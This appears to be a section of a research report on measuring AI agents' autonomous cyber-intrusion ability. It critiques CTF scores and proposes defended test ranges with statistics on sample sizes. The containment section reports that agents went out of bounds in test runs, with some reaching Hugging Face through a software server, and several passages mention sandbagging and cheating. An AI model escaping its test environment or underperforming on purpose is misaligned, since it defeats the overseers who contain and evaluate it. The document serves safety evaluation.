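These are anecdotes from someone who sells experienced testers' time, and he doesn't report how often testers without a CTF background make the same mistakes. But other evidence supports the view that the job includes a lot that contests leave out. When Trippe and colleagues asked 50 military specialists to rate 12 abilities for computing and cyber jobs, four of the top five involved communication, such as understanding technical documents and writing clearly. Dawson and Thomson also argue in *The Future Cybersecurity Workforce* (2018) that security staff need social intelligence, though they acknowledge that there is little quantitative evidence about what makes such staff successful.

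Contests give some practice in teamwork, since the average team in the survey of 195 entrants had five members. But a professional also has to work with the customer's administrators and managers, who may not welcome the findings. Some contests try to include this side of the job. In the 2017 final of the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition, ten teams of six students tested a fictional company, and each team then had 15 minutes to present its results, according to Security Intelligence's *CPTC 2017* (2017).

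Several of these omissions hardly matter to someone assessing an AI agent. A criminal doesn't write a report or stay within an agreed scope, and needs only one way in. CTF players' habit of stopping at the first flag is therefore a handicap only in penetration testing. Caution matters in both roles, because a crashed server attracts attention. Since supervisors rate penetration testers partly on skills a criminal doesn't need, their ratings are a poor measure of intrusion ability, and a low correlation between CTF scores and those ratings wouldn't show that good players make poor intruders.

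### Contest rankings now that players use AI

Contest rankings were easier to interpret when players did all the work themselves. *The Death of the CTF* examines 423 machines on Hack The Box, where players race to take over deliberately vulnerable computers. The time until the first player gained full control fell by about 16% a year between 2017 and 2025. For the hardest machines, the median time fell from over 15 hours before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to about 5 hours afterwards.

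The paper acknowledges that this is a correlation, but argues that AI is the best explanation because the drop got larger with difficulty. Its figures don't show that pattern: from the easiest tier to the hardest, the drops were 47%, 32%, 27% and 67%. The midpoints of the two periods are also more than four years apart, so a steady decline of 16% a year would cut the times by about half. Only the hardest tier fell by clearly more than that, and it had just 15 machines in the later period. AI may well have sped players up, but growing numbers of players, better tools and more published solutions could also explain much of the drop.

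*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* provides more direct evidence from a contest in which people worked with AI. Eight of the ten highest scorers had previously attended two or fewer CTFs. Among participants who rated themselves low on CTF expertise but high on AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate to high scores. Hacking skill still helped, since participants who rated themselves high on both generally scored best.

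If contestants used AI, an employer can't tell how much a high ranking reflects the applicant's own knowledge of security. That may not matter if the applicant will have the same tools at work. It matters more for AI benchmarks that use human solve times to measure difficulty, because a challenge that a team finished in an hour with AI help will look easier than an equally hard one from 2020.

### Why an agent's score means something different

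A validity coefficient describes the population in which researchers measured it. Even if a study found a correlation of 0.5 between people's CTF scores and their job performance, the same correlation might not hold for language models.

When a person solves an expert challenge, an employer can safely assume that the person also has basic abilities the contest didn't test, such as remembering in the afternoon what they were doing in the morning, or telling a login page from the page behind it. Contests have no reason to test these abilities because practically every human entrant has them. An AI agent may solve the same challenge without having them. ARTEMIS, for example, found flaws that professionals missed, but mistook a return to the login page for a successful login.

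The results of seven contests that Anthropic entered with Claude in 2025 show how uneven an agent's abilities can be.

| Contest | Who it was for | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | Mainly high school students | 32 of 41 challenges, 297th of 10,460 teams |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human | Open to people and AI agents | 19 of 20 challenges, 30th of 161 teams |
| Airbnb | Invited technology companies | 15 of 30 challenges, 39th of about 180 teams |
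| PlaidCTF | Experts | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | Experts | No challenges solved |
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, regional qualifier | College teams defending a network | 10th of 28 teams |
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, regional final | College teams defending a network | 6th of 9 teams |

In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days. In the regional final of the defence competition, one server played a text animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged on. The animation filled Claude's working memory, so the software summarised the contents and started a new session, which no longer included the goal of logging on. Claude never got into that server. A student who could defend the rest of the network would have ignored the animation.

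People can easily draw opposite conclusions from the Hack The Box contest. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents*, the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and matched the human teams on them, but humans "far outperformed" them on the final multi-step challenges. This is the organiser's account, from an announcement of a product for testing agents. Anthropic's account suggests that the contest had 20 challenges in all. If so, the gap consists of a single challenge, which no AI team and only about 14% of the human teams solved. The two accounts also give different dates and numbers of teams.

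Claude's rank of 30th is misleading too. Speed affected the ranking, and the researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late. It would have come 22nd if it had started on time. But several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, which a human player can't do. So an agent may be better at some things than a person with the same score, and worse at others.

These contests are old by the standards of the field. *The Death of the CTF* reports that an agent called Cybersecurity AI won the Neurogrid contest later in 2025 with 41 of 45 flags. Agents have also become much better at long tasks, as the Astra models' runs on Zero Energy show, so the trouble with the aquarium may no longer occur. But newer models can still improve at one ability without improving at another. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios but scored almost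 the same on evasion.

One reply is that agents' abilities also tend to go together. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and *The Price of Intelligence* combined many benchmarks into a capability estimate that tracked two outside measures. Claude's contest results offer some support, since it usually struggled with the same challenges as the human teams. It solved nothing in PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams. If a general ability explains most of an agent's scores, a high CTF score should be evidence of skills that the CTF didn't test.

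This is a good reason to expect some correlation between CTF scores and intrusion ability, but correlations across benchmarks probably overstate it. These correlations are often calculated across models released years apart, and newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children are taller and know more words, but it is a poor guide to vocabulary among ten-year-olds.

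Mixing old and new models raises the correlation between CTF scores and success on real networks, whereas range restriction lowers it. The same formula gives a rough estimate of the increase. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 among models released in the same month. If adding older models triples the spread of CTF scores, the correlation rises to about 0.69. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone choosing between two current models.

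A strong correlation would also not show whether the best model is good enough. A ranking can be enough for an employer, who can train the best of ten applicants after hiring her, but a tester needs to know whether an agent can complete an intrusion. Before April 2026, AISI could rank models by how many steps of The Last Ones they completed, but none had completed them all.

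## Designing evidence that would establish autonomous intrusion ability

To learn whether an agent can break into defended companies, testers would have to let it attempt complete intrusions on several realistic networks while a security team tried to stop it. Most of the parts of such a test already exist, but no published test appears to have met all these conditions. Zero Energy had no responders, and in the ARTEMIS trial the university's staff let the attacks continue.

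### Fixing the claim in advance

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide by practitioners, recommends starting from a threat model, which is an account of who might attack whom and how, and deriving the test from it. For the upper rungs of the ladder of claims, the testers might write this down before the first run:

"Given only a company's name and internet addresses, the agent copies a specified research file to a server it controls, within 72 hours and before the security team declares an intrusion. It does this on more than half of well-maintained Windows networks at companies with 200 to 500 employees, without human help and for no more than $1,000."

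Other testers might reasonably choose different numbers, but they need to choose them before the test starts. Otherwise they could extend a promising run until it succeeded, or argue afterwards about whether an analyst's half-finished note counted as detection. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, which leaves room for argument about how many is enough.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues for stating an evaluation's assumptions explicitly. For an intrusion test, these would include that the test networks resemble those of the companies in the claim, that the security team is about as good as theirs, and that the model is using its full ability. The testers should also say which result would count against the claim, and give a dated copy of the whole plan to an outside organisation.

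One run can test several claims. If the defending team notices the agent but the agent still gets the file, the run counts as a failure for the claim about staying undetected and a success for the claim about taking over a hardened network.

### Networks without an arranged solution

Builders of test networks can add ordinary security mistakes at random, since planting a path makes a network easier to break into and a network with no mistakes would be unlike any real company's. Suppose an audit finds factory passwords on some device in 30% of similar firms and a forgotten server in half of them. A program could add each mistake at its observed rate, without anyone checking whether the mistakes connect. Some networks would then have an easy route, some a difficult one and some perhaps none, much as real networks do.

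The networks also need old equipment, simulated employees who log on and off, and harmless faults that set off alerts. Testers should vary these conditions to see whether the result depends on any of them. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) did this for defensive agents, changing the user traffic, the attacker's strategy and the layout of the network.

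To keep the networks unseen, the builders should finish them after the model's training and keep them off the internet. The developer also has to agree not to train on the test transcripts, because the next model may otherwise learn the networks' layout from them before it is tested.

The agent should attack from two starting points, in separate runs. Suppose it reaches the file on 12 of 20 networks when it starts from an employee's laptop, but on only 3 of 20 when it starts from outside the network. Entry is then the main obstacle, and the agent seems to get past it about a quarter of the time (15% divided by 60%). This estimate assumes that the access the agent gains is as useful as the laptop, which may not be true.

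Testers should check that the agent works before adding defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* first ran its attacker on undefended commercial practice networks, where it took over every machine. After a check like this, a failure against defenders is much less likely to be due to a broken scaffold.

### A response team that doesn't know when attacks will come

A security team that knows when an attack will start will be watching for it then. It would be better to have the team monitor the networks for, say, 12 weeks and to start each attack at a random time. A company that already monitors many customers could, with its managers' agreement, add the test networks to its list so that its analysts see them as ordinary clients.

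The schedule needs long periods without an attack, because a detection time means little without a false alarm rate. A defending team that declared an intrusion every morning would detect every attack within a day, but a real company would soon ignore its alerts. The team should also have to keep the business running, since it could otherwise stop any intruder by disconnecting everything.

Testers can use several teams of analysts and attack the networks in random order to limit how much the analysts learn about an agent's habits. They should report results for each team, because an average could hide that one team caught everything and another caught nothing.

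### Recording what people and machines did

A log of human interventions should record the time, the person, the exact instruction and the reason for each. Suggesting that the agent look at the mail server is a hint, unlike restarting a crashed machine. The plan should specify in advance that any hint makes the run an assisted one, which counts as evidence about people working with the model, not about autonomy.

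Someone may find a fault in a test months after it was run, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* therefore argues that every evaluation should leave a record like those companies keep when they change a live system: which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. An evaluator can then identify the affected runs without discarding the rest.

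### What to measure besides success

| Measure | How to record it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time to objective | Hours from the first action to the copied file | Shows how fast defenders must respond |
| Time to detection | Hours until an analyst declares an intrusion | Shows how much warning the company gets |
| Actions per alert | Logged actions divided by genuine alerts | Measures how noisy each action is |
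| Damage | Services stopped, data changed, accounts locked | Separates a theft from an accident that halts the business |
| Cost | Money spent on all runs, divided by successes | Shows which attackers could afford it |
| Recovery after eviction | Share of evictions after which the agent regains access | Shows whether one good response is enough |

Several of these measures can mislead on their own. Suppose one agent takes 4,000 actions and sets off eight alerts, while another takes 400 and sets off four. The first gives analysts twice as many chances to catch it, even though it looks stealthier by actions per alert (500 versus 100). The report should therefore include the total number of alerts.

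Average times are misleading if they cover only successful runs. If an agent gets the file within five hours in three runs and reaches the 72-hour limit in the other seven, its median time is at most five hours among the successes but more than 72 hours over all ten runs. The same is true of costs. If each run costs $168 and half of the runs fail, the average cost per success is $336.

Testers need to test recovery after eviction deliberately, because an agent that nobody catches never has to recover. In some runs, they could wait a fixed number of hours and then tell the response team which laptop the agent started from. The team would respond as usual, and the testers would see whether the agent had another way back in.

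### Comparison groups on the same networks

An agent's success rate depends on how hard the networks are and how good the defenders are. Comparison groups help separate these factors from the agent's own ability.

A scripted attack tool runs a fixed sequence of known techniques without AI. If it also gets the file, the network was weak, and the agent's success adds little to what ordinary criminals can already do. Running an older model on the same networks, as was done with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, shows how much of the result is progress.

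Testing a human red team, professionals hired to attack networks, on the same task gives readers a familiar baseline for judging the agent's result. If the professionals reach the file undetected on every network, the defenders were poor. If neither they nor the agent reach it on any network, there may have been no route to the file, so the agent's failures are weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

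It is difficult to choose fair terms for comparing an agent with human professionals. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At the ARTEMIS researchers' rate of $60 an hour for a professional, $168 would buy less than three hours of human work, while 15.4 hours would cost $924. Testers should probably report comparisons at both equal cost and equal time. They also need enough people, because anyone who attacks the same network twice will remember it from the first attempt. In the study of defensive agents, the human comparison group had five members, three facing one attack policy and two the other. They could use only a dashboard and a simple web form, so their results are weak evidence of what a well-equipped professional would do.

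Using the same networks for every group also saves a lot of testing. Suppose a newer model takes over 13 of 18 networks and an older one takes over 8 of those 13. The newer model succeeds on all five networks where their results differ. If the models were equally good, that would happen by chance 1 time in 32, or about 3%. If they had attacked two different sets of 18 networks, a gap this large in the newer model's favour would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

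### How many networks the claim requires

To show that the agent succeeds more than half the time, the testers need to reject a true success rate of 50% or less. If the rate were exactly 50%, the agent would succeed on all of four independent networks with probability 0.5^4, or 6.25%, and on all of five with probability 3.1%. The smallest test that can meet the usual 5% standard therefore uses five networks, and the agent must succeed on all of them.

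A test with only five networks allows no failures, so it would reject many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would pass only a third of the time. Larger tests can allow some failures.

| Networks | Successes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 80% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 8 | 7 | 50% | 94% |
| 11 | 9 | 62% | 98% |
| 13 | 10 | 75% | Over 99% |
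| 18 | 13 | 87% | Over 99% |

The testers have to choose one row before they start. If they began with five networks and kept adding more until the agent passed any row, an agent with a true rate of 50% would pass nearly 10% of the time, twice the intended error rate. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable. Early stopping can save money, but the plan for a pass-or-fail claim must include the stopping rule and allow for its effect on the error rate.

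Showing that an agent can't do something takes more networks. Putting its true success rate below 10% with 95% confidence requires 29 failures in a row, because an agent with a 10% rate would fail that many times with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7%. A single success would raise the requirement to 46 networks. Five failures on five networks are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

Even an intrusion success rate just under 10% would worry anyone responsible for many small firms. Bounding the rate below 1% would require testing 299 networks without a successful intrusion.

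### Why runs can't replace networks

It would be much cheaper to build five networks and attack each of them 12 times, but repeated runs on one network tend to end the same way. If *k* networks each get *m* runs, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on one network, the runs are worth about

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five networks, 12 runs each and a ρ of 0.8, the 60 runs are worth about six. Sixty networks with one run each would be worth 60. More runs on the five networks hardly help, since the total can never exceed 5 / 0.8, or 6.25.

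Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether an agent gets into a particular network every time or one time in ten, and how much its speed varies. A sensible plan might be to run the agent three times on each network and count only the first run towards the claim.

Five networks that one team built from the same templates may share a blind spot, just as five runs on one network do, so using different builders helps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success conclusively establishes a lower bound on ability, but statistical predictions apply only to tasks drawn from the same set. If all the networks represent small Windows offices, 18 successes out of 18 still don't give a success rate for hospitals or cloud companies.

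### Evidence from outside the range

Other kinds of evidence can cover what a range leaves out. The cost and risk entries in this table are rough judgments, because few organisations publish figures.

| Source | What it adds | Cost | Main risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended ranges | Whole intrusions, repeated under control, against responders | High | The agent gets out of the range | Reflects the builders' idea of a company |
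| Authorised live tests | Real users and accidental weaknesses | Moderate to high | Disruption and exposed data | The owner limits the attack, and nobody can reset the network |
| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | Confirmation by owners that flaws are real | Low | A flaw leaks before the repair | One flaw is not an intrusion |
| Exercises such as Locked Shields | Many skilled human teams under pressure | Very high | Low in a closed network | Defenders know an attack is coming |
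| Honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) | A count of attempts as well as successes | Low | An intruder uses the decoy to attack others | Agents are hard to tell from scripts, and good attackers may avoid decoys |
| Incident forensics | Real victims, motives and defences | Moderate | Exposure of victims' secrets | Failed attacks are mostly missing |
| Uplift trials | How much a model helps people | High | Participants learn to attack | Results soon go out of date |
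| Expert judgement | A way to weigh conflicting evidence | Low | Confident mistakes guide decisions | Weak record on forecasts |

Locked Shields is an annual exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia has run since 2010. A red team attacks, and teams from the participating countries defend. In 2022 there were 24 defending teams, averaging 50 experts each. If organisers added an agent to the red team, it would face 24 sets of defenders on practically the same network. The results would show how much the agent's success depends on the defenders, which a range with a single security team can't show. They wouldn't show how its success varies between networks.

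Honeypots and bounty programmes can supply the count of failures that incident reports lack. A honeypot's owner sees the failed attempts, and a bounty programme can count an agent's false reports along with the real flaws it finds.

Experts could improve their record by writing down forecasts before each test. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. This was wrong, but it was useful because AISI had made the forecast in advance. Forecasts collected over many tests would show whose judgement deserves weight where no test exists.

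### Containing the agents

The break-ins of 2026 made realistic tests harder to run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. With the NCSC's support, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and environments. It then resumed most of its evaluations.

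These changes matter for the protocol because a network without a planted path may have no solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive behaviour, and it now checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Testers can't make that check when there is no intended route. The problem is worse in a test meant to show inability, because the agent gets stuck in almost every run.

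In July, agents went out of bounds in about 8% of AISI's runs. If every run carried that risk independently, 29 runs would have a 92% chance of at least one such case. A sealed test should have far fewer such cases than the July runs, which had open internet access, but the testers still have to plan for an agent that tries to go out of bounds.

Mathur reports that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. That is safe but unrealistic, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical for realism. A compromise is to build a small imitation of the internet inside the range, with documentation, software downloads and public websites for the fictional companies. Even this needs care, because the agents that reached Hugging Face got out through the server that supplied them with software.

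Safety systems also affect the score. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic now uses a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A run that ends this way is inconclusive, since the agent might still have reached the file by a permitted route. Testers should report such runs separately and calculate the success rate with and without them.

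### Cost, secrecy and time

Running the model is now a small part of the cost. One run on each of 29 networks would cost about $4,900 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, while keeping one analyst on duty around the clock for 12 weeks, again at $60 an hour, would cost about $121,000. Building the networks would probably cost more than either. Zero Energy took five months to build, so one team building 29 such networks in turn would need 12 years. Random variation and automatic generation could shorten this, but would make the networks more alike.

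Few organisations can afford such a programme. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has £360 million in government backing, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year.

Keeping a test secret protects it but makes it harder to check. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with the American centre, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that held-out data let people trust the results. Such data do help prevent contamination, but readers then have to trust the evaluator about everything else. Evaluators could let an independent reviewer inspect the networks and logs, and could publish each network after retiring it.

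Testers also need access to the models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a September Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies hadn't confirmed this. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a British minister said in October that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Testers can compare developers' models only while all the developers cooperate.

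Time may be the hardest obstacle. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying of Zero Energy, "It was solved the first time we used it." A 12-week trial of one model could end after its successor is released. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, which would leave little time to act on the results of a slow trial.

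Commercial evaluations are very short. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete one. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with 48 hours could start many runs at once but would have almost no time to fix a fault and try again.

Testers can save time by building the networks and hiring the defenders before a model arrives, then running every new model under the same plan. A success would remain a valid lower bound on that model's ability. After a failure, testers would need to repeat the test with each important release and compare the result with the older model's.

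### What official guidance requires

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to assess risks including cyber offence. Their evaluations must be reproducible and have both internal validity (the result is sound within the test) and external validity (the result is a suitable proxy for behaviour outside the test). Signatories must elicit as much capability from the model as realistic attackers could, guard against models deliberately underperforming, and normally bring in independent evaluators. As a rough guide, the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, several times as long as Irregular usually gets.

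In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks covers choosing a benchmark that fits the objective and reporting results with their uncertainty. NIST's AI centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has also recommended reviewing transcripts to detect cheating.

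A developer could follow all of this guidance and still test an agent on one undefended network, because neither the European code nor the NIST framework specifies how many networks to use or requires active defenders. The demand for external validity comes closest to requiring defenders, since a developer who claims that an agent can't get past a security team would have trouble justifying a test that didn't include one.

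AISI's published plans go further in some respects. The institute intends to add an outside start point to Zero Energy and to test other companies' models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Zero Energy is the hardest of a series of ranges AISI has built since April, so AISI may be able to produce results across several networks. It still has to add the incident response it planned in April.
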